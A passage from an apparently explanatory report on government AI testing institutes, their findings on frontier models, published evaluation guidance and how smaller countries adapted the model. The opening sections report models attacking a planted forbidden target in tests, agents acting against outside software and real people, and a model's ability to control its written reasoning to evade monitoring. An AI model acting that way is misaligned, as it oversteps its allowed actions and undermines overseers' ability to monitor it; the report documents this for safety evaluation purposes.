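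Both statements may be true, because the tests differed. In one test, OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden target inside the test environment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. In the British simulation, by contrast, the model appeared to have access to the open internet, with other people's software on it. OpenAI cautions that a score of zero on the planted target is limited evidence about other tasks, and the British result illustrates why.

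OpenAI responded only indirectly to the finding. In the system card's alignment chapter, it presents the British results with their caveats but does not comment on them. It updated the card several times, most recently on 29 September, the day after the institute's post, but none of the six entries in the change log mentions the British test. In its response to the institute's July incident, OpenAI had stressed that the test configurations "did not reflect ordinary deployment". That objection has some merit here too, since the simulations were deliberately difficult.

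OpenAI did add a relevant safeguard. A system now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when customers let the model use tools, and it can pause or end a conversation if it detects serious misbehaviour. But the company attributes the design to its experience of using Astra internally and doesn't credit the British finding. It also acknowledges that the model may do harm before the monitor intervenes.

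Other British results in the same document raise doubts about how well such a monitor can work. Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, so it would be better able to keep incriminating material out. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol could without writing down any reasoning. UK AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but had too little time to complete its tests of the model working as an agent. OpenAI's own tests supported the same conclusion. The company said it would not let monitoring deteriorate beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but did not say what the limit was.

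A developer can hardly retrain a finished model in the last weeks before launch, so this kind of finding is more likely to influence the next model. UK AISI could check whether it does by running the same simulation on each new OpenAI model and publishing the rates side by side.

### Would the companies have fixed the faults anyway?

A company that knows about a hole in its filter has good reasons to close it, whoever found it. The institute therefore contributes mostly by finding the hole, or by finding it sooner than others would have.

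The companies have many other testers. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards across three campaigns in 2025, as well as work with other outside partners. For Astra, it hired four private firms to look for jailbreaks. One measured part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Anthropic runs public bounty programmes for people who report weaknesses. With so much other testing, someone else would probably have found at least some of the same faults.

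Some of the British findings also depended on information from OpenAI, which had shown the testers its monitor's reasoning and details of how the safeguards worked. OpenAI notes that certain failures would have been much harder for a malicious user to find. Fixing a flaw that few attackers could have found is worth less than fixing an obvious one, though such details do leak and attackers improve.

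OpenAI had tested ChatGPT Agent itself, but US CAISI still found two flaws that nobody had reported. Finding them took people who understood both conventional hacking and AI agents. Anthropic values the institutes for similar reasons. Its bounty programmes bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. Governments also know things about weapons and hostile states that private firms don't.

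The Astra simulation may be the clearest case of an institute finding a problem that the developer's own tests had missed. OpenAI's tests mostly showed improvement, and UK AISI had to write a new one to expose the problem. It is also the case with no documented fix, which makes it hard to use as evidence of the institutes' influence.

Nearly all the evidence comes from the institutes and developers themselves. In September 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gave only a few paragraphs and referred readers to the companies' posts for the rest. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same twelve days later, and described the "concrete security improvements" as a result of the American centre's work. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's account for the British institute's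 verdict on OpenAI's safeguards.

Companies and institutes both gain from reporting that they cooperated successfully. The companies look responsible, the institutes justify their budgets, and an institute that depends on goodwill has little reason to embarrass its partners. Reports of individual repairs are still believable, because a company gains little by inventing a flaw in its own product. The selection of faults is harder to trust, because the companies chose which ones to describe and had already repaired most of those.

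An institute could publish better evidence without revealing how any attack works. For each report, it would record whether the developer already knew about the fault, when the developer fixed it and whether the fix passed a second test. Suppose an institute sends 20 reports to Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections. Larkfield already knew about six of the faults. It repairs 11 of the other 14, and nine of those repairs pass the second test. The institute could then claim credit for at most nine lasting repairs, which is much less impressive than 20 but easier for a sceptic to believe.

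### Has a release ever waited?

The published record contains no case of a developer delaying or abandoning a release on an institute's advice. The nearest example is again Astra. Before the launch, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements, but it did so under its own safety framework, while government tests were still to come. The US Commerce Department did cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026, but it used export controls, a power no testing institute has.

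Private advice may have delayed a launch without anyone announcing it. A developer may also fix a fault during the weeks of testing and so not need a delay, which is how the process should work. But the two institutes have tested dozens of models, and if their advice often stopped launches, at least one case would probably have become public by now.

### Models that nobody can patch

All of these repairs depended on a developer that still controlled its model. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent in a day because the product ran on OpenAI's own systems. The developer of an open-weight model can publish an improved version, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded and perhaps stripped of their safeguards. The developer may also have no agreement with the institute and no interest in making one. Testing such a model, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3,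 can warn governments about its abilities even when nobody intends to fix it.

Open-weight models also limit how long a repair to a closed model is useful. UK AISI estimates that they trail closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability. If a company released a closed model on 1 March, after an institute had helped it block a dangerous kind of hacking, an open-weight model with similar skills would then arrive between July and October. Anyone could run that model without the block. The estimate covers only cyber tasks, so the gap may be longer or shorter in biology.

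The repair is still worth making because it gives defenders time to prepare before the ability becomes cheap and widely available. The institute calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer". A hospital can replace a lot of vulnerable software in four months if it is warned at the start.

For open-weight models, the most promising safeguards are those the developer applies before release. One is filtering the training data. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found this effective in protein models, though the effect may not survive further training and the results may not carry over to general-purpose models. The developer must also be willing to filter its data before training begins, so an institute that first sees the finished model is too late to suggest it.

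A developer can also keep the weights private and give access only to vetted users. This may protect specialised biological tools less than it used to, because AI agents are getting better at rebuilding them from published papers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested this ability in a version of Astra with its biology refusals removed. According to OpenAI, Astra's rebuilt tools reached 83% of the originals' published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. An institute would need to talk to the scientists before they publish a paper on such a tool, as well as before they release its weights.

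## Writing technical guidance that developers adopt

When a developer fixes a fault that an institute found, only that company's users benefit. Guidance can also reach developers whose models the institute never tests, including some that would refuse it access. But developers can ignore guidance, and counting an institute's publications is much easier than counting the companies that changed their behaviour because of them.

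Suppose the institute that found Larkfield's filter weak in Welsh wants other developers to avoid the same mistake. It could publish guidance recommending that companies test filters in every language a model writes well. It could take that advice to a standards body, where a committee of companies, governments and other groups would agree on wording precise enough for an auditor to check compliance. It could release free software that includes a multilingual filter test companies could run in an afternoon. Or it could organise a joint exercise in which institutes in several countries test the same model in their own languages and compare results.

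### The American drafts

The US institute began with guidance on misuse. In the summer of 2024 it released a first draft of NIST AI 800-1 for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. MeriTalk described a 27-page document with seven approaches to reducing the risk of deliberate misuse, plus recommendations for carrying them out and being open about it. President Biden had given the institute nine months to help developers with this. According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), comments on a second draft were due by 15 March 2025, nearly two months into the Trump administration.

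Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software trade association SIIA, objected that many of the practices were "aspirational rather than actionable". NIST had acknowledged in the draft that the field lacked technical standards and good measurements of misuse risk, but some of the draft's recommendations depended on them. SIIA wanted the institute to label those recommendations as aspirational. The request seems fair, because a developer can't show that it has reduced a risk it can't measure, and adding the labels would take NIST little effort.

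In January 2026 US CAISI turned to automated benchmarks, a subject it could describe more exactly. These are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft, NIST AI 800-2, as voluntary practices for technical staff at developers, organisations that use AI and outside evaluators. The draft advises developers to decide what they want to learn before choosing a benchmark, then covers how to run the test and how to analyse and report the result. Following these practices doesn't directly make a model safer, but it makes it harder to choose a flattering test afterwards and publish a single number.

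A related report, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST's *New Report* presents it as joint work by US CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The method, a generalised linear mixed model, estimates how able each AI model is and how hard each question is at the same time. In a simple version, if a model has ability *a* and a question has difficulty *d*, the chance *p* of a correct answer follows from

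log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

A model with ability 1 would get a question of difficulty 0 right about 73% of the time, and a question of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. NIST researchers tried the approach on 22 frontier models and three popular benchmarks. They report that it gives correct estimates of accuracy and measures uncertainty more efficiently than methods without regression. Evaluators can also use it to see which questions are hard, which they can't tell from a plain average.

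American guidance on AI agents is at an earlier stage, and the Americans were still collecting views in early 2026. The 800-2 draft covers agent systems to some extent, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave the centre recent findings on how reliable agents are. The Box Commons' response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), mentions two further consultations, one on the security of AI agents and one on a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre.

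### Safety cases and the British advice

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has put much of its effort into showing developers how to write safety cases, which it defines as clearly structured arguments that a system is safe in one specific setting where a developer trains or uses it. It began planning this work in August 2024, at first for models more advanced than any that existed then.

Larkfield's safety case might start from the claim that releasing its model won't noticeably help anyone poison people. The company would support this with smaller claims, for instance that the filter blocks nearly all dangerous answers and that anyone trying to beat the filter will set off the account monitoring first. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. The Welsh results would refute the claim about the filter, and a reviewer could see which part of the argument had failed and what depended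 on it.

In November 2024 the institute published a template for an "inability" argument, which a developer uses to show that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities. A developer that can show this has less need for safeguards against cyber misuse. But the argument is only as good as the testing behind it, and ten failed runs leave open a true success rate of up to 26%. The argument has also quickly become less useful, since OpenAI could hardly claim that GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra was incapable of a cyberattack after both broke into the institute's hardest test network.

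Developers of such models have to argue from the strength of their safeguards instead. In February 2025 the institute proposed core principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, and in May it published an example of a safety case based on safeguards. Under this guidance, reporting a block rate isn't enough. If a filter stops 97% of dangerous answers, the developer still has to explain why the remaining 3% wouldn't give a determined attacker what they need.

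UK AISI's October 2026 statement on best practice deals with risks that emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. On 22 September, the Prime Minister had committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Twenty days later, UK AISI published the technical practices and controls it believed frontier developers most urgently needed. It argued that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems.

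The institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". For now, it is mainly asking companies to help write practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". It also named the American centre as a fellow technical authority, less than three weeks after reports that the White House had asked companies to hold models back from the British.

### Inspect and the Engineering Playbook

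The best evidence that anyone has adopted an institute's methods comes from software. UK AISI released Inspect, its toolkit for running evaluations, in spring 2024. Testers use it to set up repeatable tests with one or more steps, run them on different models, score the answers and keep detailed logs. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and other abilities.

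The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* names some of the users of Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then retired its own framework. It cited features "which would take us months to build ourselves" and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR has built its cloud testing platform on Inspect and contributes code. Other governments use it too, though the institute doesn't say which, and more than 240 people have contributed to the main package. The institute has an interest in presenting Inspect as widely used, but replacing in-house software with it, as Apollo did, is a fairly strong form of adoption.

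The Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, documents the infrastructure around Inspect. It has five layers:

- **Evaluate** is the testing framework itself.
- **Isolate** covers where to run untrusted code, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- **Connect** manages calls to the companies that supply the models, so that an organisation can audit them and control costs.
- **Run** is the researcher's working platform, including data and computing.
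- **Scale** covers hosting the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

A new institute can copy the whole design or use only parts of it. It should read the second layer alongside UK AISI's later account of its tightened controls, because five weeks after the Playbook came out, agents in one of UK AISI's tests were acting against real people.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the established standard for public bodies, charities, testing firms and AI companies. Shared software would lower costs for new testing firms, although the government would have to keep supporting it. Any error in the software would also affect everyone who uses it. If Inspect cut off long answers by accident, a dozen organisations might get the same wrong score and take their agreement as confirmation.

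Another weakness of ready-made public tests is that developers may have trained their models on the questions. NIST has started a programme that avoids this by testing models on data they have never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will begin with large models that handle both images and text. Because the questions are secret, outsiders can't inspect them and have to trust NIST to have chosen good ones.

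Apollo and METR, however, are evaluators that don't sell frontier models. Their use of Inspect shows that British methods have spread among testers. A developer could run every test in the collection without changing its filters.

### The International Network

Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. All but Kenya had signed the Seoul statement six months earlier, as had Germany and Italy, which are not on the network's member list.

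By February 2026 the international network of AI safety institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The new name omits "safety", as do the new names of the institutes in London and Washington. The members describe the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluations. Ten governments can probably agree more easily on this narrower job, since they can share a method for measuring a model's hacking ability without agreeing on how much is too much.

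In July 2025 UK AISI published an account of an international exercise on testing AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, so its results are more useful for running such tests than for judging which model is safe. The joint work of the British and American institutes, such as their assessment of Kimi K3, has been more useful for findings about particular models.

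The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, held alongside a large machine-learning conference. By then, members had answered some of the questions they left open in February. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system, such as a bank's chatbot, rather than the model inside it. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details such as jailbreaks and weapons-related questions. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to start by asking which decision the result will inform, and to run light tests before deciding whether to test further.

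The meeting coincided with the publication of the Network's first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It builds on the American 800-2 draft and adds detail for independent evaluators, particularly on elicitation. An evaluator should define precisely what a test measures, check that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard, and find out whether the model may have seen them in training. If another language model marks the answers, people should check a sample of its marks. The evaluator should also keep full logs, record whether the safeguards were on, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test.

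The most specific advice is about splitting questions between tuning and testing. UK AISI already tunes on one set of tasks and scores on another to avoid inflated results, and NAAIMES calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

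With a small benchmark, this advice has a price. Suppose an evaluator has 200 questions and uses 4 for experiments, 147 for tuning and 49 for the final test. If the model gets 60% of the final questions right, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 49) ≈ 0.07

or seven percentage points. On all 200 questions it would be about 3.5 points. The evaluator has removed a bias but doubled the random error, and could no longer tell a model that scores 60% from one that scores 65%. In a footnote, the Network accepts that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set usually matters more.

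The document's omissions matter more for guardrails than its content. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps real people, or tests of how a model is inclined to behave. These tests produced most of the worrying results of 2026. The Network's members have promised further guidance, with particular attention to agents. The document's intended readers are independent evaluators, so a developer that wanted to follow its advice would find very little about how to build a filter.

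### Speed and legitimacy

An institute can publish quickly. UK AISI published a statement 20 days after the Prime Minister's speech, and the first American draft on misuse came out within about nine months of the presidential order. Agreement among governments takes longer. The Network published its first guidance 20 months after its founding, on what is probably the least controversial part of evaluation.

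Formal standards are slower still. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares them with AI companies' own safety frameworks. Risk management standards offer well-tested terms and practices because they developed over many years in fields such as medical devices and aviation. But those for AI predate general-purpose models, and their publishers update them less regularly than companies update their frameworks, so they suit frontier AI poorly. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every few months, a standard that takes three years to agree will describe models that are no longer in use.

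The slow process does bring in more people. RAND researchers who studied how to secure compliance with AI security standards found that involving affected groups supports both legitimacy and adoption. NIST's consultations involve these groups to some extent. Civil rights groups responded to the 800-2 draft in *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), and the Princeton researchers also responded. But the draft was open for comment for only 60 days, and the centre did not plan to publish the responses. A standards committee has to deal with its members' objections before it can agree a text, whereas an institute can finalise its guidance without changing anything in response to comments.

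Institutes could write early drafts of standards and take them to the standards bodies. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they are well placed to do this because they have technical expertise, the standing of a government body, and the ability to bring people together. It proposes three possible groupings: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, the US and China with other signatories, and a globally inclusive arrangement.

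The Seoul group would be the easiest to assemble, and the Network is already close to it. But it would leave out China, whose developers release many of the leading open-weight models and so most need practices that developers apply before release. The arrangement with both the US and China would fix that, but it looks much harder now than it did in 2024, because US CAISI's task list includes ensuring American dominance of international standards.

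Companies have been signing texts that the institutes didn't write. In July 2026 the US government was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). By October the White House and several leading companies had published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but said it left other questions of frontier AI governance open.

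LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed ten principles for "responsible development" in December. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the principles after King Charles invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland. Negotiations took about two months, which is fast, and any institute would want those signatories. But the principles are broad. An engineer can't work out from a commitment to a "human-centred approach", for example, which languages to test a filter in.

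### Publication and adoption

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the most useful count of what developers have promised. It compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

| Practice | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
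| Protecting a model's weights from theft | 11 |
| Ability thresholds that trigger stronger measures | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Bringing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 |

These numbers look encouraging, but they don't show that the institutes caused companies to adopt these policies. METR itself introduced the idea in 2023, and a company piloted the first policy that September, before any national institute existed. Governments did help at the 2024 Seoul summit, where sixteen companies agreed to publish policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, developers also had legal reasons to write such policies, because EU and Californian rules covered much of the same material.

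The institutes have given their most detailed advice on elicitation, yet it is the least common practice in the table. The policies of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia did not include it. Companies may do elicitation better or worse than their policies suggest, because a policy records only an intention. Even so, if published guidance had much influence on its own, more than seven policies would probably include it.

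Developers will probably pay more attention to a recommended practice when someone they depend on asks for it. One model RAND proposes is a government programme that authorises AI developers for federal use. Developers that ignored its security standard could lose federal business, but the standard wouldn't bind companies that don't want that business. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that the UK's national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. The Box Commons adds that insurers increasingly use evaluation results to decide what to cover. A developer might well ignore an institute's advice on filters for a year, then adopt it within a month because a hospital group made it a condition of a contract.

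Before publishing guidance, an institute should find out what developers already do, so that it can later tell whether the guidance worked. Suppose two of the five leading developers already test their filters in every language, and four do a year after the guidance comes out. The institute can then ask the two that started for their test records and their reasons. If one changed because of the guidance and the other because a customer insisted, the institute can report one adoption resulting from its guidance.

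## How Canada, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Kenya adapted the model

Most members of the International Network have few or no frontier developers at home and much less money than the British institute. A government in that position can still build its own tests of leading models, choose a subject that the larger institutes neglect, rely on partners' results, or give the job to a research body that already employs scientists. Most governments combine these approaches. Singapore and South Korea put their institutes inside research organisations, Japan attached one to a government IT agency, and Canada pays outside scientists for much of the research. Kenya takes part in the network through an envoy.

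### Four institutes and an envoy

| | Host | Legal basis | Money per year (US$) | Staff | Speciality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | federal industry department | government decision, 2024 | about $7m | unclear | deepfakes and other synthetic content |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | government designation | about $8m | unclear | testing whole applications |
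| Japan | IPA, a government IT agency | government decision, 2024 | about $2.5m, from one supplementary budget | about 30 | guides and tools for businesses |
| South Korea | ETRI, a state electronics research institute | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | unclear | unclear | helping domestic companies manage risks |
| Kenya | no separate institute known | none known | none known | none known | none announced |

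Canada's institute has a budget of C$50 million over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister. That is about 8% of what the British institute gets, at the exchange rate for 8 June 2026 in Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). In *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the government promises C$50 million to expand the institute, but this may be the same money, because Counsel Public Affairs, a Canadian consultancy, attributes it to the 2024 budget in a breakdown.

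Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, puts the figure for Singapore at about A$11 million a year, though this may include other work. The Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* mentions a S$50 million grant for all the centre's work, starting in October 2022. If the grant runs for five years, it comes to roughly Weatherall's figure each year.

The Japanese amount is the least certain. Japan's Cabinet Office lists ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, and the conversion to pounds uses its own older, rounded exchange rate. At the British institute's cost per technical employee, ¥380 million would pay for about three people. Japan's institute has around 30, partly because some also hold posts at IPA or the research institute RIKEN.

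The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) compares this with about 200 staff at the British institute and about 60 at the American centre. NIST's budget presentation does not include a head count for the American centre.

### What a borrowed host costs

Japan opened its institute in February 2024, only three months after the British one, because it could use an existing agency. Twelve ministries and five research organisations take part. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, assesses its projects. Murakami is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo, according to slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026).

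The institute calls itself a "virtual organization" and acknowledges that its members work under different rules for handling information and that its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. Limits on civil servants' pay also hamper recruitment. Britain had similar trouble with pay, but it could change how its institute hired without consulting 17 organisations.

When South Korea's institute opened in November 2024, Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that it had too few people for international work and linked the shortage to the institute's position under ETRI.

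In Canada, an office in the industry department handles policy and international relations, while other organizations handle the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds scientists, had awarded ten short grants and set up two longer projects by November 2025. The National Research Council was running 13 more projects chosen by the government. This arrangement lets Canada use its strong university laboratories without hiring their staff. But research grants take time to award, so the institute can't rely on them when a developer offers a model for only ten days of testing.

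### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea wrote its institute into an AI statute. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. APAA (2026), an association of Asian patent attorneys, notes a one-year grace period. The Act combines support for the AI industry with duties on companies. In Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, officials described its safety duties for frontier AI as a world first, although EU and Californian rules already imposed many of the same duties.

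The Act gives the institute a secure place in law but apparently little power. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the science and ICT minister is to establish, designate or operate an institute that researches and analyses safety risks and works on cooperation. The institute already existed, so the Act mainly made it harder to abolish. In the article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the safety institute appears beside an AI policy centre, in a chapter about promoting AI's development and building trust. Companies have to produce the self-assessments, documentation and risk reports for "high-impact" AI, which come much later, in Articles 33 to 35.

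Asia News Network describes a larger role for the institute, overseeing assessments of safety and trust, which could mean anything from drafting a checklist to running tests. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, urged legislators to amend Article 12 so that the institute could test systems already in use, monitor failures and publish what it found. It also urged them to drop computing power as a criterion in the Act, arguing that it predicts risk poorly. The government promulgated a newer text of the Act in January 2026, four months after ITIF's paper, and Article 12 still covers the institute.

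CSET's English translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* lists student assessment among the high-impact areas. At present, a company selling an AI marking system would assess the system's risks itself. Under ITIF's amendment, the institute could, for example, test the system on 500 essays that teachers had already marked, check whether it marked down pupils from certain regions, and publish the result.

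The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, seemed to envision a gentler role, telling reporters at the opening that the institute was "not a regulatory agency" and would make sure it didn't obstruct companies expanding abroad. Its first concrete product was a consortium of 24 domestic companies, universities and other bodies. At the launch, each member presented what it could contribute, which is a reasonable start for a support organisation but provides no evidence about whether any model is safe.

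Canada's June strategy, by contrast, contains no plans for AI-specific regulation and relies on updated privacy rules and an online safety law, according to Geist (2026) in *AI for All, Details to Follow*. The Canadian institute therefore has no AI statute to help enforce.

### Applications, languages and local harms

To illustrate Singapore's speciality, suppose a hospital group there builds an appointment assistant on the model from Larkfield, the invented developer. The model passed every test in London, but the assistant can also open patients' bookings. Testers pose as relatives and ask to move "my mother's appointment". In 9 of 60 attempts, the assistant reveals the clinic and date of a stranger's visit. London's testers couldn't have found this because their copy of the model had no access to patient records.

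The Singaporean institute's advice on testing systems, which the AI Security Institute summarised in July 2026, covers realistic test environments, representative data and a mix of automated and human marking. It also recommends measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it. In the hospital, that means checking the other 51 attempts too. If the assistant opened the wrong patient's file in 14 of them and didn't mention it, a test that looked only at the final answers would count those 14 as successes.

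A large institute would leave this work undone for practical reasons. One frontier model may support thousands of applications, each with its own data, users and local rules. The British and American institutes also concentrate on threats to national security, so a problem like a leaked clinic appointment falls outside their focus.

Testing applications also suits a small institute because it doesn't require access to a model before its release, so the White House can't stop it by asking a developer to wait. The hospital can also repair the fault without Larkfield's help, by restricting which records the assistant may open. If the hospital refuses, Singapore's own regulators at least have jurisdiction over it.

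Singapore also spreads its methods through a red-teaming challenge, in which participants try to make AI systems misbehave. Japan's institute brought private security companies to the January 2026 session and intends to use what they learned in its work in Japan. The challenge has therefore trained some foreign testers, though training testers does not in itself make a product safer.

Language testing depends more on people than on computers, because someone has to write natural requests and judge whether the answers would help. If testers sent 200 requests in each of ten languages and spent five minutes marking each answer, the marking alone would take about 167 hours, divided among speakers of the ten languages. Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to a joint exercise led by Singapore and the UK. British testers could hire speakers of all three, but the same hours would probably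 be more useful spent on English, because far more of the attackers they worry about can use it.

Some Canadian work covers bias, which the UK institute said in 2025 it would not focus on. One of the two longer CIFAR projects studies dialect bias, where a model serves people worse because of how they speak or write. The other studies fake evidence entering the justice system, which fits the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's stated interest in synthetic content, including impersonation and fraud. The institute and Australia led work on a shared research agenda on synthetic content, which the Network published in July 2025. The agenda lists problems for researchers to work on, and its effect on deepfakes is unknown.

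Japan's institute has focused on companies that use AI. More than 30 organisations have joined its working groups on health care, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking a product against a standard). Its clearest technical output is a free evaluation tool, released in September 2025 for businesses that found the institute's written guides hard to turn into tests. The institute then asked about ten companies, through a task force, where the tool fell short of their needs. The results so far are modest. By early 2026 the task force had identified possible improvements, which the institute planned to turn into specific proposals from fiscal 2026.

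Specialising has drawbacks. An institute that has spent two years on deepfakes will have few people who can judge a model that breaks into networks in five hours. It may also find faults that the people able to fix them don't care about. Larkfield's managers could dismiss a weak filter in Telugu as easily as they dismissed one in Welsh. A speciality can also reflect only what local academics already wanted to study, and this risk is higher where outside researchers propose the projects, as they do in Canada's CIFAR stream.

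### How much work do they duplicate?

The five countries' record suggests that they duplicate less of the expensive work than one might expect when ten governments each have an institute. There is little sign that any of the five runs its own large programme of pre-release tests on American models. Most of what they have produced concerns applications, languages, synthetic content or advice for local businesses, and the British and American institutes do little of that.

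The overlap is greater in guides and tools. Japan has its own guides to evaluation and red teaming, and it released its own testing tool more than a year after Britain released Inspect. Inspect mainly suits professional evaluators, while the Japanese tool is for companies new to testing. Even so, Japan could perhaps have built a simpler front end for Inspect and spent the savings on Japanese test questions.

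Coordination may waste more effort than duplication does. In March 2026, the Japanese institute had about 30 people and six teams, five of which had international coordination among their tasks. The institute also works on "crosswalks", documents that show how different guides correspond. Much of this work exists because several governments wrote guides on similar subjects. By July, the organisation chart showed only three teams, including one for evaluation and research.

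Duplication could increase if Japan carries out its plans. In December 2025 the cabinet decided to roughly double the institute's staff and have it carry out technical evaluations of models. A few days earlier, an urgent proposal from the ruling party, the Liberal Democratic Party of Japan's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), had gone further. It used the British institute as its benchmark and called for developers around the world to commission the Japanese one to test frontier models before release. The institute would work with other agencies and private firms at first, and later have the skills in-house.

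That would repeat some British tests, which is useful up to a point because a second team may catch the first team's mistake. But with 60 staff, Japan's institute would still be less than a third the size of the one it wanted to match, and it would be asking the same developers for testing time on some of the same days before launch.

### Pooling tests and reading the results

Cost is the best argument for pooling tests. In the earlier example, a thorough cyber test of one model cost $250,000. If Canada, Singapore and Japan each ran it, they would spend $750,000 to measure much the same thing three times. If one country ran it and the other two paid for biology and fraud tests, all three would learn more for the same money. Even if they pooled everything, they wouldn't match the British institute, since their combined budgets come to about $17.5 million, a fifth of its budget.

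Canada has gone furthest towards pooling its work with the UK's. In July 2025 the two countries' institutes signed a C$1 million partnership to fund alignment research. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) announced closer cooperation on 13 October, two days after the report that Washington had lifted its restriction on British testing. The two governments will exchange information on frontier risks and work on compatible standards. So far they have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

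Governments can share sensitive findings through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya are not members, so they may have to rely on published reports, and the British institute's main report on trends named no models or companies. A wider organisation might help, and in September 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of discussions with other governments about creating one, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

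Kenya comes closest to relying entirely on other people's results, which is a sensible way to begin for a government with little money to spend on testing. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it at the Network's first meeting in November 2024 (Kenya News Agency, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*). That gave Kenya a seat as the only African member, its main concrete result so far. The country was still working out an AI policy in September 2026, when officials and academics met at Daystar University to hear the findings of the *International AI Safety Report* (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*).

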